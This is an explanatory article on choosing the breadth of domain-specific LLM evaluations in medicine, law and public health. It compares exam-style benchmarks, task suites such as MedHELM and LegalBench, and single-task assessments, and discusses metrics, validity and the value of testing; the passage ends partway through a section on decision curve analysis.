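# How Broad Should a Domain-Specific LLM Evaluation Be? Exam-Style Benchmarks and Single-Task Assessments

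## Exams, task suites and single-task tests

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. It can explain a tax rule, summarise a hospital letter or draft a contract, although its developers did not build it specifically for any of these jobs. People who want to use an LLM in a domain (a professional field such as medicine, law or public health) therefore have to find out how well it works there, which is called domain-specific evaluation. Some evaluators test a model across the whole field, while others test it on a single job.

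Two evaluators in medicine might test a model in different ways. One gives it a few hundred multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing exam and counts the right answers. The other works for a hospital where clerks forward each message from the online patient portal to the nurse on call, the prescriptions desk, the appointments desk or billing. This evaluator has the model sort a thousand old messages and compares its choices with the clerks'. BABL AI's *Clinical AI Enters a New Phase, Stanford–Harvard Report Finds* (2026) lists routing patient messages among the things AI tools now do in clinics.

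The exam measures how much textbook medicine the model can apply when the case is written up tidily and the possible answers are supplied. Evaluators can also compare the score with those of other models and human candidates. The exam does not show whether the model would recognise "the patch came off again" as a matter for the prescriptions desk. The hospital's evaluator learns this kind of detail from the sorting test, including which desk would receive the most misrouted messages. But the sorting test does not show whether the model knows how to treat pneumonia, and it is only weak evidence of how the model would do at a hospital with different desks.

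### From a whole field to one job

Harris, Laurence and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks*, place domain-specific evaluations on a spectrum, from testing whether a model is applicable to a field in general to testing whether it can do a single task. They call a test's position on this spectrum its level of generality. A task here is one defined job within a domain, with a given input and a required output. Finding the termination clause in a contract is a task, but "legal reasoning" is not, because it specifies neither an input nor an output.

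Exam-style benchmarks are among the broader domain-specific evaluations. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a fixed dataset of tasks together with a scoring procedure. In an exam-style benchmark, the tasks are questions that come from professional exams or imitate them, and responses are scored against an answer key. Harris and colleagues at the UK's public health agency cite the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and the US bar exam as the usual sources.

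A task suite also aims to cover a whole domain, but it combines separate tests of different tasks, often with one summary score. Examples include LawBench in law and FinBen in finance. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) describes how the team at Stanford built MedHELM, a medical suite. The team first listed 98 tasks that health workers consider worthwhile, asked 29 clinicians to review the list, and added 23 more on their advice. The 121 tasks fall into five categories, from clinical decision support to administration, and 22 subcategories. In early 2025 the team had 31 datasets for testing, at least one per subcategory, so the suite tested only a sample of the listed tasks.

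Every test in MedHELM consists of a context, a prompt, a reference response and a metric. In one item, the context is a note about a 70-year-old man with poorly controlled blood pressure and a previous serious bleed. The prompt is a request for his HAS-BLED score, a points system for bleeding risk. The reference response is 4, and the metric is exact match. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, answered 4, while a much smaller model from Alibaba answered 3 and scored zero.

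Single-task assessments, at the narrow end, test how well a model does one task, usually on inputs like those it will receive in use. The hospital's message test is an example. Harris and colleagues mention others from the literature, including diagnosing neuro-ophthalmic diseases and generating explanations of legal terms. They observe that evaluators have often had to collect and label new data by hand for narrow assessments, but could borrow exams for broad ones. The choice between narrow and broad depends mainly on the purpose of the evaluation.

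These categories can overlap. Harris and colleagues' own study is a suite of 16 public health tasks. Two of them, on genetics and nutrition, are exam-style sets of multiple-choice questions. Each of the others, taken alone, is close to a single-task assessment. In one, the model must spot possible food poisoning in restaurant reviews, and in another it must work out which country a patient meant when filling in "place of birth" on a form.

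### Accuracy, F1 and rubrics

How an evaluator scores a test depends on the form of the answer. Multiple choice is easy to score. Suppose a hiker has had two weeks of greasy, foul-smelling diarrhoea and bloating after drinking from a mountain stream, and the question asks which organism is the most likely cause. The options are (A) *Giardia*, (B) *Vibrio cholerae*, (C) rotavirus and (D) *Clostridioides difficile*. The correct answer is A, so the model earns a point for A and nothing for any other letter. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right, so 172 right answers out of 200 is 86%. Random guessing among four options would give about 25%.

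Accuracy is a less useful measure when the cases that matter are rare. In an example from McKinney and colleagues, a condition appears in only 5% of clinical notes, so a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every patient who has the condition. The same problem arises if 50 of the hospital's thousand messages are urgent.

Evaluators use precision, recall and F1, which combines the two, for such sorting tasks and for extraction, where the model must pull items out of a text. Suppose the hospital wants a list of every medicine that patients mention. Nurses mark 50 mentions in a sample of messages. The model returns 40, of which 32 match the nurses' marks and 8 do not. It misses the other 18 mentions that the nurses marked.

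- Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct: 32 / 40 = 0.80.
- Recall is the share of the correct answers that the model found: 32 / 50 = 0.64.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.80 × 0.64 / (0.80 + 0.64) = 0.71.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays near the lower of the two. If a model returned only five medicines, all of them correct, its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.10. The ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 would be 0.18.

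With several labels, F1 can be calculated in two ways that can give very different results. Micro-F1 weights labels by how often they occur, while macro-F1 weights them equally. Harris and colleagues report mainly micro-F1, and they note that it equals accuracy when each item has exactly one label. In that case, it has the same weakness as accuracy. A model that marks all thousand of the hospital's messages as routine gets a micro-F1 of 0.95. Its macro-F1 is 0.49, the average of 0.97 on routine messages and 0 on urgent ones. A reader who sees only an F1 of 0.95, without the type, can't tell whether the model found any urgent messages.

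Free text is harder to score, since two good replies to the same patient may hardly share a sentence. Older automatic metrics count the word sequences an output shares with a reference text. Stanford HAI points out that adding or omitting the word "fever" barely changes this overlap but may change the patient's care. Many evaluators therefore use a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring a free-text answer. For example, if a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee, a rubric might award 5 points for warning that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, 3 for advising the patient to speak to a pharmacist or the clinic before taking any, and 2 for naming signs of bleeding that need urgent care. A reply that includes the warning and the signs but not the advice scores 7 out of 10.

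Either people or another LLM can apply the rubric. McKinney and colleagues call human review within a clinical workflow the gold standard, though it is slow and reviewers do not always agree. An LLM judge is cheaper, but they advise using one from a different model family than the model under test, because models can strongly favor their own family's output. They also advise having people re-score a sample.

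### How professional exams became benchmarks

Professional exams existed before anyone needed to test LLMs. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and Changaramkumarath, 2025) explains that countries use medical licensing exams to determine whether candidates meet a minimum level of competence. Experts had already written the questions and agreed on the answers, and researchers could use the pass mark to compare models with people. A researcher could test a new model in an afternoon and get a result that a newspaper reader would understand.

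Jin and colleagues published MedQA in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Within a few months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, researchers had tested OpenAI's models on the bar exam, the USMLE and accountancy questions. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that people give these models human exams because they tend to think of the models as if they were human.

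The method has since spread well beyond medicine and law. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) applied it to four certification exams in privacy and AI governance, using the same answer key as for human candidates and comparing each model's percentage score with the known passing threshold. *KokushiMD-10* (2025) covers 50 complete Japanese licensing exams, five years' worth for each of ten health professions. Of the 33 models tested on the exams in text form, 12 passed at least one. The method was still in use in July 2026, when *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) applied it to the licensing exam for American nuclear reactor operators.

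However, the human pass mark is an imperfect standard for judging models. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025) uses a common threshold of 70% for one group of certificates and treats a model that reaches it as comparable to a minimally qualified candidate. Another group has no fixed threshold because the examiners adjust it to the difficulty of each version. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025), a benchmark of Korean licensing exams, mostly follows the official rule of at least 40% in every subject and 60% on average. But Korea passes only a certain proportion of its would-be lawyers, so for their exam the benchmark uses a typical cut-off of about 54%. The benchmark also leaves out questions with images, and many Korean candidates must pass further exam stages to get a licence, so a model that passes the benchmark may have met only part of the licensing requirements.

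Essays are hard to score automatically. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a paper on a Polish legal qualifying exam, notes that earlier attempts to test models on legal exams needed human examiners for the essay and practical sections. Benchmark designers who want to test many models quickly therefore have a reason to keep only the closed questions.

MedQA is the standard example of an exam-style medical benchmark. Each item has a clinical vignette (a short description of a patient), a question about it and a set of answer choices, and the score is accuracy. Alaa and colleagues describe the items as USMLE questions, while McKinney and colleagues more cautiously call them USMLE-style questions. The vignettes contain little beyond what a candidate needs to answer the question. MedQA was the most frequently used benchmark in the papers that Alaa and colleagues examined, although the field had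 not settled on a common one. Models have since achieved near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams, according to *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi and colleagues, 2026), the journal paper on the Stanford suite.

### Construct validity and criterion validity

The usefulness of such a score depends on the test's validity, a concept Alaa and colleagues borrow from psychological testing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. People often treat a high MedQA score as a sign of medical knowledge, but the test would have poor construct validity if models could earn that score by recognizing how examiners phrase wrong options. Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as accuracy on real patient records.

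Many theorists now treat criterion validity as one kind of evidence for construct validity, but it still helps to distinguish them because a test can have one without the other. Suppose every billing message in the hospital's test set carries the footer "Sent from the payments page", and the model sorts messages by that footer alone. Its score doesn't measure whether it understands what patients write. The score will still predict the model's error rate at that hospital very well as long as new billing messages carry the footer, but not if a website redesign removes it.

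Researchers have directly checked the criterion validity of exams for human candidates. Alaa and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Norcini and colleagues on the relation between USMLE scores and doctors' later professional success, but see no compelling reason to assume that the exam is similarly valid for LLMs. To learn whether a model's exam score predicts its performance on real cases, researchers have to test the model on real cases.

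### What evaluators have tested so far

Alaa and colleagues looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical LLMs from the preceding five years. In 60% of them, the evaluation relied on public benchmarks built from medical exams, and in 40% it relied on hospital data.

*A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, the best-known count, by Bedi, Liu and colleagues, later appeared in the medical journal *JAMA*. It classified 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024. Only 5% used data from real patient care, while 44.5% tested medical knowledge, for instance with licensing questions. Accuracy was measured in 95.4% of the studies, but only 4.6% considered any aspect of deploying a model to real users. Few covered routine office work, with four studies on clinical note-taking and one on billing codes.

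The gap between 40% and 5% is probably due largely to which papers were sampled. Highly cited papers tend to come from large groups, which are more likely to have access to hospital records. Bedi and colleagues included every relevant study returned by two literature databases, many of them small studies that tested ChatGPT on a set of questions.

In a newer and far larger review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to help sort 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 (37%) set exam-style tasks, 1,857 (40%) used simulated scenarios and 1,048 (23%) used real patient data. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found a similar share in a single specialty, with 45 of 187 studies (24%) testing models on real patient data. The reviewers could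 not identify the data source for another 48.

Some of the rise from 5% to 23% may be progress, but the two reviews selected and classified studies differently, so the size of the change is uncertain. Using real patient data also does not ensure that a study tests the job a hospital has in mind, and only 19 of the 1,048 studies were prospective randomised trials. Chen and colleagues found that at least a quarter of all the studies had a sample size below 30. A model that gets 27 of 30 cases right has a measured accuracy of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%.

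## What makes a test broad or narrow

Two of the assessments mentioned above are narrow in different ways. A test on diagnosing neuro-ophthalmic diseases covers one small area of medicine, while a test on explaining legal terms covers one task but can use terms from any area of law. Harris and colleagues found that, across the literature, narrow evaluations in medicine have commonly covered a sub-field, such as osteoarthritis or bariatric surgery, while those in law have tested a task or ability, such as reasoning from statutes. A single scale from broad to narrow doesn't capture this difference, so it helps to split the level of generality into three ranges.

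### Subject, activity and setting

- Range of subject matter is how many branches of the field (specialties in medicine, areas of law) a model must know about to do well on the test.
- Range of activity is how many kinds of work the model must do, such as answering questions, summarising, drafting, assigning billing codes or advising. Two items involve the same activity if the model gets the same kind of input, must return the same kind of output, and a marker could apply the same standard to both.
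- Range of setting is how many different circumstances the inputs come from, including institutions, users, document types and languages.

A medical licensing exam is broad in subject, ranging from cardiology to psychiatry, but narrow in activity, because the candidate nearly always reads a short case and picks an option. It is also narrow in setting, because one examining body writes all the cases in one language and one house style.

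Suppose an evaluator collects records from twenty hospitals and has a model write a discharge summary for each patient. The test covers a single activity, but it is broad in subject if the patients come from every ward, and broad in setting if the hospitals differ in their record systems and writing habits. If the hospitals sent only records of hip replacements, the test would be narrow in subject but still broad in setting. If they all belonged to one chain and used the same template, the settings would vary less than the number of hospitals suggests.

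Large collections can also test a narrow range of activities. *Enterprise Benchmarks for Large Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2024) brings together 25 datasets from finance, law, cyber security and climate, but almost all the tasks are classification, picking out names and figures, question answering or summarisation. A bank that wants a model to draft replies to complaints would learn little from it about drafting. The public health suite from Harris and colleagues covers even fewer activities, only classification and extraction, but a wide range of settings. Its texts include journal abstracts, restaurant reviews, questionnaire answers, official guidance and news headlines, and their average length ranges from 14 characters for a place of birth to about 6,000 for a piece of a journal article.

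"Diagnosis" is harder to classify as broad or narrow, because people use the word "task" in different ways. According to *It Takes Two to Tango* (2023), a paper on how language-processing researchers define tasks, the word can refer to a format (a kind of input and an expected output) or to an underlying skill. Diagnosis is one task if defined by its format, in which a model receives a case description and names a disease. It could be hundreds if defined by skill, since spotting early dementia in a clinic letter has little in common with spotting a fracture in a radiology report. Harris and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 classified five diseases from health records, with F1 scores ranging from 0.75 to 0.96 depending on the disease. Someone who needs to find only the disease with the 0.75 score should treat it as a separate task. An evaluator who reports a score for "diagnosis"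 should therefore list the diseases and describe the records.

### LegalBench and LawBench

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) combines narrow tests into a broad collection. Its 162 tasks come from 36 sources, some of them existing datasets and some written by lawyers for the project. The paper groups the tasks by type of legal reasoning, starting from IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion), a scheme that American law schools teach.

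One of their examples is a company that sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. The issue is where its "principal place of business" is. The rule, from a Supreme Court case, is that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct it. Applying the rule means noticing that the chief executive and board work in California, so the conclusion is California. Guha and colleagues added two types that do not fit the scheme: interpreting legal texts and understanding how legal arguments work.

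The table gives their task counts and the 2023 scores of GPT-4, the strongest model tested at the time. The item counts come from *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training models that includes LegalBench among its tests.

| Type of reasoning | Tasks | Items | Example | GPT-4 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 17 | 11,599 | Does this forum post raise a question about welfare benefits? | 82.9 |
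| Rule-recall | 5 | 9,809 | What are the four requirements for certifying a class action in US federal court? | 59.2 |
| Rule-conclusion | 12 | 2,227 | Does commercial code or common law govern the sale of this bike? | 89.9 |
| Interpretation | 118 | 59,611 | Does this clause give one party the right to audit the other's books? | 75.2 |
| Rhetorical understanding | 10 | 6,239 | Does this sentence from a judgment define a term? | 79.4 |

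The remaining type, rule-application, reuses the twelve rule-conclusion tasks but requires the model to explain its answer, which a person with legal training marks.

Each task is narrow enough to give a specific result. In sixteen of the issue-spotting tasks, the model reads a post from an online legal advice forum and decides whether it involves a given area of law. All sixteen use the same format, but GPT-4 scored 70.6% on torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) and over 95% on immigration, traffic and estates. Guha and colleagues concluded that LLMs must be assessed for legal uses "on a task-by-task basis".

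The collection as a whole is broad but uneven. Contracts and corporate law account for 116 of the 162 tasks. Six families of related tasks supply 121, including 38 from CUAD, a dataset of annotated contracts, and 34 from MAUD, a dataset of merger agreements. All the tasks are in English, and most concern American law. The tasks also vary less in what they require than the list of reasoning types suggests. Of the 162, 112 have two possible answers, 35 are multiple choice, 8 involve sorting into several categories, and only 7 call for an open answer.

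This unevenness affects any summary score. In a plain average over tasks, the 38 CUAD tests account for nearly a quarter of the score, while the one test on hearsay accounts for 0.6%. Averages within a task type can also depend on a single source. GPT-3.5 beat Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, on 12 of the 16 forum tasks, but lost to it on the only issue-spotting task from another source, which asked whether a bill affects a particular company. A reader who saw only the issue-spotting average would think GPT-3.5 was slightly better at spotting issues, even though the evidence comes mostly from forum posts.

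Current models score higher, and their scores are closer together. On the *LegalBench* leaderboard run by the evaluation company Vals AI, Claude Fable 5 was first on 13 October 2026 with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The twentieth model was less than three points behind the first. GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to the GPT-4 of the original study, scored 80.46%. The leaders are so close that the overall score is little help in choosing between them, though they may still differ on individual tasks.

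*LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a suite for Chinese law, has far fewer tasks but covers a wider range of activity. It arranges 20 tasks in three levels taken from a well-known classification of learning goals. Two tasks test memory, such as reciting an article of law given its number. Ten test understanding, such as correcting mistakes in a legal document or finding the points on which the two sides of a lawsuit disagree. Eight test application, such as predicting a prison term in months, adding up the money involved in a crime, or answering a question from a member of the public. The number of tasks in a suite is therefore a poor guide to its breadth. LawBench is still limited in setting, since it covers one country's law and nine of its tasks use data from a single series of Chinese legal AI competitions.

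GPT-4 scored highest of the 51 models that Fei and colleagues tested, but answered only 55.2% of the multiple-choice questions on basic legal knowledge correctly. Newer suites for Chinese law rely more on free-text answers and rubrics. In *LexRubric* (2026), the Chinese models Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.5 both scored above 73%. Most strong models did better on questions from the judicial exam than on legal consultation, where users' accounts are longer and more varied. *PLawBench* (2026) found that the ranking of models changed considerably from task to task. An overall ranking would not show that GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 were stronger on procedural work, while Gemini models and Qwen3-Max did better on tasks that needed deep logical deduction.

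### Difficulty, realism and specialised models

A test's breadth does not determine its difficulty. Two of the narrowest tasks in the public health suite differed in difficulty for the open-weight models that Harris and colleagues tested. Every model scored above 80% micro-F1 at spotting possible food poisoning in restaurant reviews, but none reached 60% at sorting people's descriptions of their contact with an infected person into risk categories, which required applying a detailed protocol. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better on both tasks.

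In law, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, updated in August 2026, tests one activity, legal research, across eight areas of US law. The model searches case law and the web and writes an answer, which an LLM judge marks against a rubric written by practising lawyers. Claude Opus 5 came first with 55.29%, although it scores 86.97% on LegalBench, which covers a wider range of legal activities. Part of the gap arises because an answer counts as correct only if it meets every requirement in its rubric, and the average rubric has about nine. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of nine requirements would get full marks on only 63% of questions. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.58%.

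Strict marking does not explain everything. The same model got full marks on 77% of health law questions and 41% of family law questions, though those areas had only 30 and 22 questions. Every model also did worse when it had to reconcile conflicting authorities, such as courts that disagree.

Realism is how closely a test's inputs and required work resemble those in actual use. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that LegalBench and similar suites measure reasoning on material that a lawyer has, in effect, already prepared. It accepts their scores as a reasonable proxy when a lawyer will be using the model. Nobody has established how the scores relate to the help that people representing themselves in court would get. LegalBench's forum posts are a partial exception, because ordinary people wrote them. But the model is still given a question, such as whether the post is about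 public benefits, that the person who wrote the post may not know to ask.

Adding more tasks of the same kind would make LegalBench broader but not more realistic. Its CUAD tasks lost realism when they were adapted for the suite. In the original dataset, a model must find the relevant passages in long contracts. Guha and colleagues turned this into yes-or-no questions about single clauses, partly because, when the project began, most models could read only a few pages at a time. The adapted tasks leave out the search for the clause, which a lawyer reviewing a contract still has to do.

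Narrow tests can also be unrealistic. For their task on contact with an infected person, Harris and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 254 questionnaire answers, modelled on forms from the mpox outbreak. Legal Research Bench, by contrast, covers a broad range of subjects and is fairly realistic, because practising lawyers based the questions on research that comes up in their work.

The breadth of a test is also independent of whether the model is a specialist. Both general-purpose and legal models can take broad or narrow tests, and the specialists do not always score higher. General-purpose models took the first six places in LawBench in 2023. In *LexRubric*, they still beat most of the legal models, probably in part because many of the legal models were older. The legal model GLM Legal was 15th on Vals AI's LegalBench leaderboard with 86.23%, behind general-purpose models from Anthropic, Google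 and OpenAI. A specialist may still be better value, since GLM Legal's listed price was less than a hundredth of the leader's.

A specialist model's results can also vary sharply within its own field, so its score on one task can give a misleading picture of it. Fuzi-Mingcha, a small Chinese legal model, scored 25.2 out of 100 at reciting articles of law, against 15.4 for GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge it got 7.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. LawBench counts a reply as wrong if it contains no option or more than one, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

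### Covering a field without redundant questions

A broad test has to cover the field without asking much the same thing many times. Repetitive questions add to the cost of running the test and give the repeated topics too much weight. *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called COMP-COMP, named after its two aims, comprehensiveness and compactness. Comprehensiveness means that the questions reach every part of the field, and compactness means that they contain little redundancy.

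The method treats the field as a space of meanings and works in five steps:

1. Collect material about the field, such as web pages, and split it into pieces. A text encoder, a program that turns text into a list of numbers, gives each piece a position in the space, so that pieces with similar meanings lie close together.
2. Estimate how densely the pieces fill each part of the space. For a set X of m pieces at positions e₁ to eₘ, the density at a point d is f_X(d) = (1/mh) Σ exp(−‖d − eᵢ‖² / 2h²). Each piece adds a smooth bump around its position, and h sets the width of the bumps.
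3. Build a source collection from the material in batches. A batch goes in only if its density pattern has a low correlation with that of the collection so far (below 0.05 in the main experiment), because a high correlation would mean that it mostly repeats what is there.
4. Write a first set of questions from the collection, using templates for structured data such as staff lists and an LLM for ordinary text.
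5. Compare the densities of the collection and the questions, write new questions where the questions are too thin, and repeat. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. If the density at some point is 0.04 for the collection and 0.01 for the questions, the result is ln 4, or about 1.4, which indicates a gap. Equal densities give zero. A threshold controls how far the process goes in filling the gaps.

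Chen, Wu and colleagues also add user questions from FAQs and public forums. They used the method to build PolyBench, a set of 24,883 questions about one university's staff, courses and departments.

Five models finished in the same order on 424 PolyBench questions as on the full 24,591. That is encouraging for smaller benchmarks, but most of the five had widely spaced scores, so a small sample was enough to rank them. It might not be enough for models as close as the current leaders on LegalBench.

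The result on MedQA is less convincing. The method cut the test from 1,273 questions to 28, and the accuracy of a small Llama model rose from 68.4% to 78.6%. A good short version of a test should give about the same score as the full one, but Chen, Wu and colleagues count the higher score as a success because performance did not fall. The rise may be chance, since 22 correct answers out of 28 give a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 90%. A set this small could not reliably detect a real difference of ten points, and it cannot include more than one or two questions from each medical specialty.

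Chen, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that COMP-COMP also assumes a closed field, one whose knowledge is largely finite and can be collected. That is plausible for a university's course list, but less so for case law, which grows every week. The method also assumes that the collected material represents the field, so a topic missing from the web pages will be missing from the test unless users happen to ask about it.

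Another assumption is that texts with similar meanings are redundant as test material. Two questions about a drug's dose, one for an adult and one for a newborn, may lie close together in the space, yet a model could get the first right and the second dangerously wrong. Covering the space evenly is also a choice. If half of the questions a student office receives are about fees, an evaluator for that office may want half of the test to be about fees, even if that looks repetitive.

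Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, deal with redundancy more simply. Their program extracts about 300 keywords from a field's research papers and merges those with nearly the same meaning. It then takes sentences related to each keyword and cuts them off just before a technical term, which the model has to predict. In a sentence about reinforcement learning, for instance, the model should continue "the use of an Experience" with "Replay". An evaluator can apply this method to a whole discipline or a single research area, so the range of subject matter is easy to adjust, but the model's task is always to complete a sentence.

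Both methods measure coverage of subject matter, but neither can identify from a set of documents which activities matter in a field. Chen, Wu and colleagues chose PolyBench's question formats themselves, and MedHELM consulted clinicians for its list of tasks.

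## How the purpose of an evaluation settles its breadth

Harris and colleagues consider the purpose of an evaluation the main factor in choosing how general it should be. They find broad evaluations most useful for understanding what a model can do in a field, for developing or fine-tuning a new model (fine-tuning is further training on examples from one field or task), and for deciding which existing models to examine more closely. They write that task-specific evaluations are generally crucial for deployment and for tasks or data new to the model, such as an organisation's private records.

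The claim comes from their review of the literature, and they do not test it. It depends on four premises:

- Different purposes need different measurements.
- A broad test provides the measurements that people need when they develop or shortlist models.
- A broad test does not provide the measurement they need before deployment.
- A test of the particular task does provide it, and is worth what it costs.

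### The measurement each decision needs

A law firm that wants to cut a list of twenty models to three needs a ranking, which can be right even when the scores are wrong. If an exam is easier than real legal work and inflates every model's score by 15 points, the order stays the same and the firm still picks the right three.

A developer who has retrained a model needs to measure the change from the previous version. Suppose the old version answered 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 820. Taken separately, each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the improvement could easily be chance. But both versions answered the same questions, so the developer can look at just the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the new version gained 50 correct answers and lost 30, McNemar's test, which McKinney and colleagues list for paired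 results of this kind, gives a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split.

A hospital considering whether to let a model sort patient messages needs an error rate it can compare with a threshold, such as the 4% of messages that its clerks now send to the wrong desk. An exam that inflates every model's score by 15 points would be useless here. McKinney and colleagues describe setting the threshold in advance, so that the model either passes or fails.

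The hospital may also want to know how the model affects outcomes, such as how soon patients get answers. The error rate does not show this, because staff might ignore the model's choices or spend all the time they save checking them. To measure the effect, the hospital has to compare staff who have the model with staff who do not, ideally assigned at random. McKinney and colleagues point out that choosing the outcome for such a trial is hard. Researchers can attribute some outcomes to the model fairly clearly, but those that matter most to patients, such as deaths, have many other causes.

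| Purpose | What the decision needs | Test that usually provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting models | A ranking | Exam-style benchmark or task suite |
| Developing a model | The change between two versions | The same broad test, run on both |
| Deploying a model for one job | An error rate to compare with a threshold | Single-task assessment on local data |
| Deciding whether to keep or extend it | The effect on outcomes | Trial with the people who use it |

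"Deployment" is still a vague purpose. Harris and colleagues add that the right method also depends on the type of task and the outcome of interest, which might be bias or robustness instead of accuracy. A bank that worries about treating some customers' complaints worse than others' needs a separate error rate for each group, because the rate could be 3% overall but 12% among people who write in their second language.

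### How well the premises hold up

The close scores on LegalBench and the shifting order in PLawBench suggest that rankings from broad tests are more useful for ruling models out than for choosing the best one. In the public health suite, the open-weight model with the best overall results came first on only 8 of 16 tasks. An evaluator who uses a broad score to draw up a shortlist should therefore keep the list fairly long.

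Broad scores also have some use for deployment, since a model that scores high on legal questions may well be more likely to read contracts carefully. But converting 86% on bar exam questions into a miss rate for termination clauses in one firm's leases requires data that connect the two, and getting those data requires testing models on leases. Harris and colleagues write that the results of their own suite are not sufficient to endorse deployment without assessments in context.

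The link between deployment and narrow tests has exceptions. If a hospital gives all its staff a general assistant, questions will come from every department, and a test of message sorting would cover very little of what the assistant does. A company building a model only to find termination clauses has little use for a broad test, even early in development. In both cases, the test should be about as broad as the work the decision covers. This rule usually leads to the same choice as the rule from Harris and colleagues, because developers tend to sell to a whole field while organisations tend to automate one job at a time. Where the two rules differ, the breadth of the work is the better guide.

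Evaluators should let their aim determine an evaluation's breadth, but it is doubtful that they do. In the *JAMA* review of healthcare studies, far more researchers tested medical knowledge than used data from real patient care. Some may only have wanted to measure a chatbot's medical knowledge. Others probably used exam questions because they were free, unlike patient records.

McKinney and colleagues draw a similar distinction in medicine, but theirs depends more on the setting of the test than on the number of tasks. Capability evaluation tests whether a model has the broad knowledge, reasoning and task-completion abilities that healthcare requires. It also covers practical matters such as cost per query and response time. Clinical application evaluation tests whether the model performs in its intended clinical context. A benchmark that only requires a model to look up potassium results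 in simulated records is narrow, but it is still capability evaluation. A trial of a general assistant in a working hospital is clinical application evaluation, no matter how many kinds of work the staff use it for.

They also put the two in order, with capability first. Their tiers of evidence start with benchmarks on past data and move on to silent deployment, in which the model processes live cases but staff do not act on its output. The last tier is a randomised comparison with routine care. A hospital that follows this order uses broad tests early, when many models are still candidates, and runs the expensive tests only on the one or two that remain.

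### What a test is worth

Whether a task-specific test is worth its cost depends on the decision, as an invented example shows. A company reviews 20,000 contracts a year and is considering a model that would do the work automatically. Automated review saves $3 a contract. Whenever the model misses a clause that the present reviewers would have caught, the company loses $60 on average. If m is the miss rate, meaning the share of contracts with such a miss, the net value of the model per contract is

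V = 3 − 60m

The model is therefore worth using only if m is below 5%. Based on what other users have said, the company thinks the miss rate is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. At 2%, the net value is $3.00 − $1.20 = +$1.80 per contract. At 8%, it is $3.00 − $4.80 = −$1.80.

Without a test, the gain and the loss cancel out, so using the model has an expected value of zero, the same as not using it. Suppose a test on the company's own contracts would establish the rate. There is a 50% chance that the test would show 2%, in which case the company would adopt the model and gain $1.80 a contract, and a 50% chance that it would show 8%, in which case the company would keep its reviewers and lose nothing. The test is therefore worth 0.5 × $1.80 = $0.90 a contract, or $18,000 on 20,000 contracts, and the company should pay no more than that for it.

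An exam score that leaves the odds at fifty-fifty doesn't help the company make this decision, even if it is the highest score ever recorded, because the expected value is still zero. The same score could be very useful to a developer choosing between two versions of the model.

An exam that carried some information about contract review would be worth something. Suppose half of all models get a high score, and 70% of those have the lower miss rate, compared with 30% of the models that get a low score. After a high score, the expected value of using the model is 0.7 × $1.80 − 0.3 × $1.80 = $0.72 a contract, so the company uses it; after a low score, it does not. Since half of all models score high, the exam is worth $0.36 a contract, or $7,200 in total. In general, a test that identifies the correct miss rate with probability q, whichever rate is true, is worth 0.90 × (2q − 1) dollars a contract.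 The value of a broad score to someone deploying a model therefore depends on its criterion validity for that task.

The company's own test does not have to be perfect. The company could check the model's work on 200 contracts and accept the model if no more than eight contained misses. This would lead to the wrong decision about 2% of the time, whether the true miss rate was 2% or 8%, so the test would be worth about $17,300. If a lawyer charged $25 to check each contract, the test would cost $5,000.

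Sometimes the test is not worth running. With only 500 contracts, a perfect test would be worth at most $450. If the company were already 90% sure that the miss rate was 2%, it would use the model without the test. A perfect test would then be worth $0.18 a contract, because it would only protect the company against the remaining 10% chance of a loss.

In real decisions, miss rates are not limited to two values, and an average cost of $60 may include one clause in a hundred thousand that would ruin the company if the model missed it. A firm worried about such a clause would care more about which clauses the model misses than about the average.

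Medicine has a related method called decision curve analysis, which McKinney and colleagues consider most useful when a model's output leads directly to a clinical action. It compares the net benefit of following the model with the net benefit of treating everyone or no one. The formula is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

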